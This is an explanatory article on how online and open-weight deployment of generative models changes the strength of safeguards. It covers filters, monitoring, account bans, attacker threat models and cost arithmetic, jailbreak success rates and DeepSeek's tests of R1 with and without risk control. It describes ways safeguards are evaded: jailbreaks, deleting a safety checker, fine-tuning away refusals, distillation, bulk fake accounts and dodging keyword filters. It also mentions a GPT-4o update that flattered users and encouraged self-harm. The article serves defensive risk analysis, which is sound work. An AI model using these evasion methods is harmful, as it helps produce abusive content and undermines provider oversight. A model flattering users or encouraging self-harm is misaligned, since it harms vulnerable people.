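# Online and offline deployment of generative models: how each changes the threat to safeguards

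## What online and offline deployment mean

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media in response to a prompt, usually a written one. Its developer can deploy it online or offline. In online deployment, the model runs on servers its provider controls, and users send requests and receive outputs. People use the image generator Midjourney this way, through its maker's interface. In offline deployment, the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and users run the model on hardware they control. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, for example.

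Developers usually add safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model to produce harmful output, such as sexual images of real people or help with a weapon. How well a safeguard works depends a great deal on where the model runs. A hosted service can apply a filter to every request, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filter out.

### Weights and what they compute

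Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them slightly whenever the model makes a mistake on an example. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Anyone else who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, whether to adapt it to medical note-taking or to undo the developer's safety training.

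A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. Some models first generate intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", in the same way. Models also generate trained refusals this way. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after certain prompts, but no separate rule in the program forbids other words.

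Image generators of the diffusion type have several parts, which Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, set out. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A denoiser starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a compressed representation of a picture, steered by the encoded prompt. A decoder expands that representation into pixels. Older versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open family, need tens of denoising steps for a good image, while the faster SDXL-Turbo needs between one and four. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, write the whole pipeline as a composition of functions, which in simplified form is

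image = decoder(denoiser(encoder(prompt), noise)).

Some systems add a safety checker, a separate program that takes the finished image and returns either the image or nothing. The other three parts work equally well without it.

### The path of a hosted request

When someone asks a hosted image service to alter a photograph, the request arrives through an account. The provider can therefore tie it to a customer, whose identity it may have checked, and can end that customer's access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer checks, misuse monitoring and the enforcement of usage rules among the things a developer can do because it controls the interface.

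An input filter comes next. The 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI's published account of the product's risks and safeguards, describes two checks at this stage. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and any request it judges to violate them never reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, then examines the text and pictures going into the generator. If nothing stops the request, the generator runs, subject to any limits its training built into its weights. The second model then inspects the image before the user sees it.

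Text services are set up in much the same way. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how its Azure OpenAI service checks both prompts and completions with classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories. The filters do not apply to prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper, and a customer's configuration can change how the filtering behaves. We therefore can't determine which checks a request goes through just from knowing that the model is hosted.

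The last stage is the log, which covers many requests, whereas the filters check one at a time. Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct. The signals include how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and completions and how severe it is. Authorised Microsoft employees may assess flagged cases. A long run of borderline prompts from one account forms a pattern, even though a single one may mean little. A provider can also monitor parts of the system that the user never sees, and Bengio and colleagues mention the hardware, the model's internal computations and its chain of thought.

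All of this makes a hosted product a system, not just a model. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. Outsiders can test only the system. For this reason, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) classifies the protections of Midjourney and DALL·E 3 separately, as "black-box safeguards" that nobody outside can examine. When such a service declines a request, the user often cannot tell whether a filter or the generator caused the refusal, so the refusal is poor evidence of how the weights would behave on their own.

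### What is left after the download

Someone who downloads the weights gets the model and, at most, a copy of some of the software that surrounded it. This user needs no account to use the model. Input and output filters run only if the user chooses, and any log stays on the user's machine. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or recall copies already downloaded.

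Developers can still ship filters with the weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this valuable. Filters help a business that wants a well-behaved product, or a person who doesn't want to see a violent image by accident. But Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the model can trivially disable such a filter. In image generators, according to Li and colleagues, the output filter is separate code, and the user can remove the line that calls it. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, but they worry about the highly motivated few.

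Safeguards can usefully be divided into external and built-in ones. External safeguards, such as account checks, filters and monitoring, run outside the model. Built-in safeguards are part of the model's weights. A built-in safeguard may be a trained tendency to refuse, or a gap in the model's knowledge that the developer created by keeping certain material out of the training data or later training the model to forget it. Only built-in safeguards are necessarily included when someone downloads the model.

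Papers differ on which safeguards they call internal, and this can mislead readers. The 2024 survey includes both edits to a model's parameters and methods that steer the model's calculations while it generates. Xiahou and colleagues describe most steering methods as external, removable modules, because they leave the weights unchanged and the weights still represent the unwanted concept. Their description is more useful for judging a downloadable model. A steering method may act deep inside the denoiser but be absent from the weights file, so it has no effect when a user runs the model without it.

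Even a safeguard built into the weights is not permanent, because the user can fine-tune the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing (2026)* notes that, for text models, separate guard models that screen inputs and outputs remain useful in a running service but cannot prevent anyone from changing the weights.

### Offline means control

An offline deployment can run on a computer that is connected to the internet. Bengio and colleagues write that people run downloaded weights "on their own computers or cloud accounts". A user may rent a server in a data centre and let the model browse the web. The deployment is still offline in the sense that matters for safeguards, because the user decides what software runs around the model and whether to alter the weights.

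The same model can be offline for one party and online for another. Suppose a company downloads an open model and sells access to it through a website. The company holds the weights, so it can add or remove safeguards without the original developer's involvement. Its customers can only send requests, and they face whatever checks the company has chosen.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share it with few conditions, and many would also expect an open-source AI model to include its training code and data. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms. The weights matter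 most for safeguards because having them is enough to run and fine-tune a model. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it does not technically prevent them once a user has a copy.

There are several degrees of access between a secret model and a fully open one. The list below is adapted from one by Bengio and colleagues, and also shows who runs the model.

| Level of access | What users can do | Who runs the model |
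|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | The developer |
| Hosted access | Use it through one application or website | The provider |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | The provider |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with their own examples | The provider |
| Open-weight | Download and run it | The user |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, under licence limits | The user |
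| Fully open | The same, without use restrictions | The user |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. The fourth row is an awkward case because a customer who fine-tunes through an API changes the model's weights without possessing them. Tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal computation to remove a safeguard or add a capability, can therefore also happen in online deployment. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the tampering studies they cite used such interfaces. The provider still has an advantage because it can inspect the training examples and test the altered model before it serves any answers.

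Developers lose much of their control over a model when they distribute its weights, but doing so has several benefits. A hospital or law firm can protect its privacy by running the model on its own machines instead of sending confidential records to a third party. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and groups that could never afford that can fine-tune an existing one for a minority language or for legal drafting. Researchers can study an open model's internals and look for flaws, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights spread power over AI more widely. Whether these benefits justify a particular release is disputed and depends on what the model can do.

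### Black-box and white-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of a system they can access. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also reveals the architecture, weights and intermediate calculations. Online deployment roughly corresponds to black-box access, and offline deployment to white-box access. *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a defence for hosted image services, lists what the provider withholds in the black-box case: the weights, the training data, the generator's intermediate representations and the settings of the defence.

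White-box access can let an attacker both read a model's weights and change them. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) considers an attacker who knows everything about an image generator, but tests it with a method that only reads the weights. The method computes gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the model's result, and uses them to search for a prompt that gets past the safeguard. The white-box adversary of Li and colleagues can also change the weights, for instance by fine-tuning. A safeguard might withstand every prompt that method finds and still fail after a little retraining, so a claim of "white-box robustness" means little unless its author says whether the attacker could change the weights.

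Attackers can also have partial access to a system. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which studied a defence that combines several models, graded attackers by their access, from full white-box down through levels of "grey-box". At one grey-box level, the attacker had the weights of only some of the models.

Online deployment only loosely determines what access an attacker has. Someone querying a hosted service may also have an open model that resembles the hidden one. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) assumed such an attacker, with paid queries to an online image generator and unlimited use of a similar local model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A service's outputs also reveal information about its model. The attacker in *RAPID* can collect prompts and the returned images and use them to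 train a substitute, a practice known as distillation. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an attacker can over time recover approximate weights or details of the architecture through an API, although safety refusals might limit how well distillation copies dangerous capabilities. An insider or a thief can also obtain full white-box access to a model that its developer never released.

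In offline deployment, a user with a local copy of a model may still be unable to modify its weights. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* discusses a method called Deep-Lock, which might encrypt a model's parameters so that only someone with the right key could modify them. The paper describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding, and ordinary open-weight downloads are not locked this way.

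## Describing the attacker in each setting

A developer who calls a model protected should also say against whom. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can access, what resources they have and what they want. The attacker's aim matters because a safeguard that hinders one aim may do nothing about another. A cap on daily requests hampers someone who wants ten thousand fake reviews, but not someone who wants one sexual image of a classmate.

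### Six questions

Once the aim is clear, six questions describe the attacker's position. Most of the answers depend on who runs the model.

| Question | Online deployment | Offline deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Access: what can the attacker reach? | Inputs and outputs, through the provider's interface | The weights and all intermediate calculations, and the attacker can change both |
| Feedback: what does a failed attempt reveal? | Often just a refusal, without the reason | Everything the model computed, including how close the attempt came |
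| Attempts: how many can the attacker make? | As many as money, quotas and replacement accounts allow | As many as their hardware allows |
| Detection: who might notice? | The provider, from its logs | Nobody at the developer |
| Repair: can the defender change the system afterwards? | Yes, for every user at once | Only in copies whose owners choose to update |
| Sharing: can one success serve other people? | Yes, until the provider blocks the method | Yes, indefinitely, as a modified copy |

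A particular system may differ from these answers. Some APIs return only text, while others also return the probability of each word. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers, therefore ties each threat model to one provider's API at one point in time. It also separates two limits on the number of attempts, which are the supply of suitable prompts and the number of queries the attacker can send. Suitable prompts are costly to produce at scale. The number of queries depends on the attacker's money, the provider's quotas and rate limits, and how well the attacker can avoid monitoring for coordinated accounts.

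A provider also has to count the attempts of all its users together. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may behave safely in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. The researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful output, and found that the highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries sampled. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

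*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) assumes an attacker on a hosted service who can send unlimited queries, has the base model and knows how the monitoring works, but lacks a secret key and never sees the detector's verdicts. The attacker wins if the first harmful response they obtain goes unflagged. Since they learn nothing from the detector, their chance of evading it doesn't improve with practice. A provider that immediately bans flagged accounts loses some of this advantage, because the attacker can see which attempts led to a ban.

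Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that the provider of a query service can withdraw it, but people keep the answers they have already received. If an image service fixes its filter, for example, the fix affects only later requests, and the provider can't delete the pictures that users have already saved.

An online threat model for an image generator might describe a person with no technical training and $100 to spend who wants one sexual image of a colleague. They use the generator through its website and see either a picture or an unexplained refusal. They can afford a few accounts, each of which the provider may ban. They can copy a working prompt from a forum, but the provider may block it the next day.

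Offline, the same person downloads a copy of the model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. They need a suitable computer but no skill. The model doesn't refuse, the developer never learns of the request, and the developer's later corrections don't reach the copy.

### Four tiers of attacker

The person in that example depends on someone more capable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of people who might misuse an open-weight model. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

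- Ordinary users don't modify weights. They run the model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and on other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have one server's worth of computing power and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents, programs that let it act on its own, around it.
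- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

A hosted provider can try to exclude some of these people, but an open release reaches all four tiers at once, and their members can help each other. Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run.

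When someone trains a safeguard out of an open model, the change is in the weights, so anyone who copies them gets the changed behaviour without repeating the training or understanding it. A test which finds that only experts can remove a safeguard therefore shows who could make the first unsafe copy, but not who will use it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

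Model size limits this effect somewhat. According to the same framework, serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. However, only the team that makes the modified copy has to pay for fine-tuning. An ordinary user still has to run the copy, which may be impossible at home for a very large language model but is practical for many image generators. Someone with better hardware could also host the copy and sell access to it.

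Not every user who can get an unsafe copy will want one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) names two obstacles, lack of skill and lack of incentive, and a shared copy removes only the first.

### What a ban costs the attacker

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a provider gains from being able to ban people. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that each attempt on a hosted model succeeds with probability s or gets the account banned with probability d, never both. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. An account may succeed on its first attempt, or on its second after one uneventful attempt, and so on. The probability that it succeeds before a ban is therefore

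s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s/(s + d).

An attacker who replaces every banned account has this same chance with each new one, so they need (s + d)/s accounts on average. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds (s = 0.001) and an account costs $50, the results are:

| Chance of a ban per attempt (d) | Success before a ban | Expected accounts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 21 | $1,050 |
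| 0.2 | 0.5% | 201 | $10,050 |

These are averages, and an unlucky attacker pays more. At the lower ban rate, an attacker who buys 21 accounts has a 64% chance of at least one success. For a 95% chance, the attacker must be ready to buy 62 accounts, which would cost $3,100 in total.

The attacker makes 1,000 attempts on average in both rows, since a ban has no effect on whether the next attempt works. Bans only make the attempts more expensive. Training the model to refuse more often also makes success rarer, but the attacker may not need any more accounts. In the threat model from *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, the detector's errors matter only when a response is harmful. If the provider bans an account for every flagged harmful response and for nothing else, s/(s + d) is the share of harmful responses that the detector misses. More refusals lower s and d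 in the same proportion, so the attacker makes more attempts but still uses 21 accounts. A better detector lowers s and raises d, so the attacker uses more accounts for each success.

Offline, d = 0. The attacker can repeat the attempt as often as their computer allows, and the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. The attacker needs only computing time and patience. The formula probably overstates the safeguard's strength, because it assumes that the attacker only prompts the model. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model instead and raise s for every later attempt.

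### Spreading the cost of one success

So far, each attacker has paid for their own attack. Suppose instead that a professional team spends $10,050, the sum in the second row of the table, to remove the safeguards from an open model, and that 10,000 people download the modified model. The team's work then costs about $1 per download, or about $100 per malicious user if only one downloader in a hundred intends harm. Each user also pays to run the model, but doesn't need replacement accounts.

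If the team spends C and N people use the result, the cost per user is C/N plus the cost of running the model. A developer can raise C by improving tamper resistance, meaning the data, computation and skill needed to defeat a safeguard by changing the model. But making the team's work ten times as expensive adds only about $9 per download in this example. To prevent the unsafe copy altogether, the developer has to make the work too expensive or too difficult for every team that might want to do it, because once one team succeeds, ordinary users can use its copy even if they could not have afforded to make one.

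People can also share a successful attack on a hosted model, but everyone who uses it needs an account and risks losing it. The provider can also read the same forums as the attackers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions based on the ideas in published attacks. Blocking one wording may leave the idea behind it usable, so sharing still saves later attackers some work.

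### How far to trust the arithmetic

The calculation treats s as fixed, accounts as independent and the hosted system as unchanging. None of this is quite true.

Attackers differ in skill, and they learn. Timm and colleagues, who tested hosted models for the research organisation FAR.AI, compared random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with combinations chosen by one experienced tester. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) were universal, compared with 385 of the expert's 500 (77%), a rate about twelve times as high.

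If experience raised s in the illustration by the same factor, the attacker would need fewer than three accounts at the lower ban rate, for about $133. This estimate omits some of what an attacker could learn, because Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. However, neither approach found a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and if the chance of success is zero, multiplying it by a factor for skill leaves it at zero. The estimated cost of an attack, roughly the price of an attempt times the number of attempts needed, varied more than a hundredfold between models.

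The chance of success also depends on the request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful queries to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 random samples per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

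These results support the warning about unlimited attempts, but they don't fit a single value of s. If s were 0.001 for every request, 10,000 samples per request would almost certainly produce a harmful response to each one, but Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to about 82% of them. A formula based on the average s can therefore be badly wrong for a particular request. Suppose s is 0.002 for half of all requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.001, but after 3,000 attempts the chance of success on a randomly chosen request is about 50%, not the 95% calculated from the average.

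However, an attacker whose request fails can reword it, looking for wordings where s is high. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude.

The assumed price of $50 per account may be far too high for a provider that requires only a phone number. A University of Cambridge index tracks the cost of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. The cheapest verifications cost 8 US cents, according to *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that throwaway phone numbers for verification typically cost less than 30 cents. At 30 cents each, the 201 accounts in the illustration would cost about $60. These prices cover only a phone check, so an account that also needs a paid subscription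 or proof of identity would cost more.

Well-funded attackers can also get accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. The Hacker News (2026) quoted the company as saying that a new account replaced each banned one, and that one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The laboratories allegedly wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to get help with a weapon, so the case is little evidence of how quickly a provider would ban someone who asked for dangerous information.

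Providers can push the cost back up by linking accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar patterns of use. If every ban in the first row of the table also exposed nine linked accounts, the attacker would lose about 200 accounts before succeeding and pay roughly as much as if the ban rate were ten times higher.

Repairs can limit an attacker's overall chance of success as well as raise the attacker's costs. Suppose the provider keeps fixing weaknesses, so that s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, starts at 0.001 and halves after every 1,000 attempts. An attacker with unlimited accounts would then have an 86% chance of ever succeeding, whereas success would eventually be certain if s stayed fixed. A downloaded model doesn't receive these repairs, but attack methods keep improving, so its original safeguards may have to withstand techniques invented after its release.

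### Measuring effort in time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure an attacker's effort in time rather than money. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer with a hosted model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has less than $30,000, and an attempt counts as serious only if it takes more than two weeks.

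The developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they spend evading the safeguards. This gives a curve, E(r), of the total time needed to get r requests answered. Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their recorded time. Another team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how much to add. Experts then adjust the estimate for methods that testers can't legally try.

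Suppose that a novice could use Q answers a day from a model without safeguards, so that r answers would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, where p is the probability that the harmful project succeeds,

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

Suppose a project needs 90 answers from the model, at three a day. Without safeguards it takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 90. Safeguards help here because some attackers give up before they finish. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the number who finish falls by four-fifths. To estimate risk, Clymer and colleagues combine the success curve with experts' estimates of how long attackers will persist, how many will try and how much damage each success would do. They then subtract the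 risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the model.

The account-ban calculation can supply part of E(r). At the lower ban rate, an attacker loses 20 accounts on average before the first success. If each account takes two hours to replace, the attacker spends 40 hours replacing them, or 400 hours at the higher rate. These figures should not be multiplied by 90 answers if the first success reveals a method that works again. The curve handles this case better because it records cumulative time, so it flattens when a tester finds a reusable jailbreak and gets the following answers quickly.

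The main model treats attempts as independent, so Clymer and colleagues simulate the sharing of jailbreaks separately. Novices begin their projects at random times, and then a jailbreak that works on every request becomes available to all of them at once. Risk grows gradually because the projects still take time. In the example, it exceeds the acceptable level after three months. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it has time to act. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic.

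Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to hosted models, and much of it no longer holds once someone downloads the model. In the hypothetical service, the developer retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price drops to what a novice could afford. Neither measure affects a copy on someone else's computer. For a person who downloads a model stripped of its safeguards, E(r) is little more than the time needed to find it and set it up, however many answers they want. If risk then begins to rise as it does in the simulation, the developer can't restrict access.

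Even for hosted models, Clymer and colleagues call their own model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. They also acknowledge that it's hard to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm, or when harm happens faster than the developer can respond. It suits a weapons project that takes months, but someone who wants a sexual image of a colleague needs only one success. In that case, the number of accounts the attacker must go through is a more useful measure.

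## Which safeguards survive the download

Once a developer releases a model's weights, some safeguards stop working, others are easy to remove, and a few take real effort to defeat. In the table below, "lost" means that the safeguard no longer restricts someone who has the weights. "Kept but removable" means that the developer can include the safeguard with the download, but a user can remove it by changing a setting, deleting some code or doing a little fine-tuning. "Kept and costly to remove" means that removing it takes a lot of data, computing power or skill.

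| Safeguard | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Lost, except as a legal threat | The developer has no account to close |
| Identity checks | Lost | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Rate limits | Lost | Only the user's hardware limits the number of requests |
| Monitoring | Lost | The developer never sees the requests |
| Repair and withdrawal | Lost for existing copies | Users decide whether to update or delete them |
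| Watermark added during sampling | Lost | The user runs the sampling software |
| System prompt | Kept but removable | The user can rewrite or delete it |
| Input and output filters | Kept but removable | The user can skip them |
| Trained refusal | Kept but removable | A little fine-tuning can undo it |
| Watermark trained into the weights | Kept but removable | Fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Unlearning | Kept and, at best, costly to remove | The knowledge may be gone or only suppressed |
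| Filtered training data | Kept and, at best, costly to remove | The user has to teach the model what it never learned |

The table covers people who run the model themselves, not customers of a company that hosts a copy.

### Safeguards that need a server

Terms of use still apply legally to a downloaded model, usually through its licence, but they are harder for the developer to enforce. A hosted provider can close an account on its own judgement within minutes. To enforce a licence, a developer has to find out about the breach, identify the person responsible and probably go to court. The prospect of legal action may deter a company with a legal department, but it won't do much to deter an anonymous harasser.

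Identity checks fail for a similar reason. Anthropic's hosted model, Claude, has an identity verification policy, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites as an example. A developer could also check people's identity before letting them download weights, but the first person to pass the check could post the file elsewhere, and anyone who got it from them would face no check.

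Removing rate limits mostly makes attacks faster. If an attacker needs 3,000 attempts and a hosted service allows 100 requests a day, one account would take 30 days, during which the provider might notice. A home computer running the downloaded model at one answer every ten seconds would finish in under eight and a half hours.

Without monitoring, the developer can't catch misuse and learns much less about how people use the model. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to study an open model's risks, weigh its downsides against its benefits or work out where to intervene. A hosted provider that sees a new jailbreak in its logs can train against it, but the developer of an open model may only hear about the jailbreak if somebody publishes it.

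Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases from 2025 to illustrate a developer's power to repair a model. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Withdrawing a faulty open model can make it much harder to find, but people keep the copies they already have.

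### System prompts and filters

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's words, for example to tell a customer-service model to discuss only the company's products. The model reads it as part of its input text. A developer can publish a recommended system prompt with the weights, but whoever runs the model can change or omit it.

Stable Diffusion, the best-known early case of a filter that came with the weights, was publicly released in August 2022 with a safety checker that examined each finished picture. The checker uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers. A picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The checker compares the picture's list with stored lists for unwanted concepts and withholds the picture if any is too similar. Because the checker was separate from the image generator, users could switch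 it off and still get the picture. Hosted image services, such as OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, then kept their filters on their own servers, so users couldn't remove them, though they could try to fool them.

The checker had gaps even for people who left it on. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, tested it on pictures that contained offensive words, such as slurs on a sign. It flagged between 27% and 46% of them, depending on which of four image generators had made the pictures. Its makers designed it to recognise visual scenes rather than writing, so this wasn't an entirely fair test. A purpose-built system that combined text recognition with a toxicity classifier flagged 50% to 91%, but Kumar and colleagues rejected it as a general solution, partly because it does nothing for open models.

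Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for methods that change the weights. Such a change can affect every picture, including harmless ones, whereas a filter affects only the pictures it flags. One existing method, AURA, dampens the parts of a model that respond to toxic content. They measured its effect with a score that rises as the writing in a picture departs further from the intended words. AURA raised the score from 1.00 to 3.56 for offensive words, but also from 1.70 to 3.90 for harmless ones, so it had made the model worse at writing in general. Their own method instead fine-tunes only the layers that produce writing, using pairs of pictures that differ in a single word. The downloaded model includes this protection, though a user could presumably reverse it by fine-tuning the same layers again.

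### DeepSeek-R1 with and without risk control

Researchers can measure how much protection a model loses when it is downloaded by testing it with and without its provider's external safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2025 with two of its own open-weight models: R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and V3, which doesn't.

DeepSeek's hosted service has what the company calls a risk control system, which isn't included when someone downloads R1. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's query with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service retracts the conversation.

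DeepSeek wrote 20 test questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For a harder version of the test, it combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was unsafe, safe or a rejection. A safe response engaged with the question and gave suitable warnings, while a rejection was either the model's own refusal or a block by the risk control system. On a sample, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human judges' more than 95% of the time. The last column here is 100% minus the other two.

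| Model and test | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone, plain questions | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with risk control, plain questions | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| R1 alone, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1 with risk control, jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| V3 alone, plain questions | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3 with risk control, plain questions | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
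| V3 alone, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| V3 with risk control, jailbreaks | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |

R1 had almost no protection of its own against jailbreaks. The hosted service looked safe because it blocked nearly everything, and it gave safe answers slightly less often than R1 alone. A company that chose R1 because of the hosted results and then ran the bare weights would have seen unsafe responses rise from 4.3% to 85.9%. The size of this increase depends on the model. V3 lost the same external safeguards but gave unsafe responses to only about a third of the jailbreaks.

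The risk control system probably looks better in this test than it would against a determined attacker. With it on, R1 gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain questions, which would be surprising if the jailbreaks were good at evading the filter. The jailbreak templates may have contained words on the keyword list, which would have triggered the filter even when the jailbreaks worked on the model. An attacker who knew about the list would avoid those words. DeepSeek was also testing its own product. These doubts apply to the results with risk control, and are no reason to think R1 alone was safer than it seemed.

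The gap was smaller when DeepSeek repeated the comparison with 9,330 questions in 50 languages and no jailbreaks. This time it gave full marks for a safe answer, four-fifths for a rejection and nothing for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with risk control. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, it scored 35.0% alone and 89.3% with risk control, but DeepSeek attributed much of R1's low score to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". A large gap on a safety benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that a model will help with something dangerous.

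DeepSeek advised other companies that offer R1 as a service to add a similar system. They can do this because V3, the model that does the reviewing, is also open-weight. But the advice can help only if whoever runs the model wants the safeguard.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

R1 had some trained refusals that a jailbreak could defeat. A newer open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, seems to have had hardly any in the areas that matter most. After its release on June 16, 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on it.

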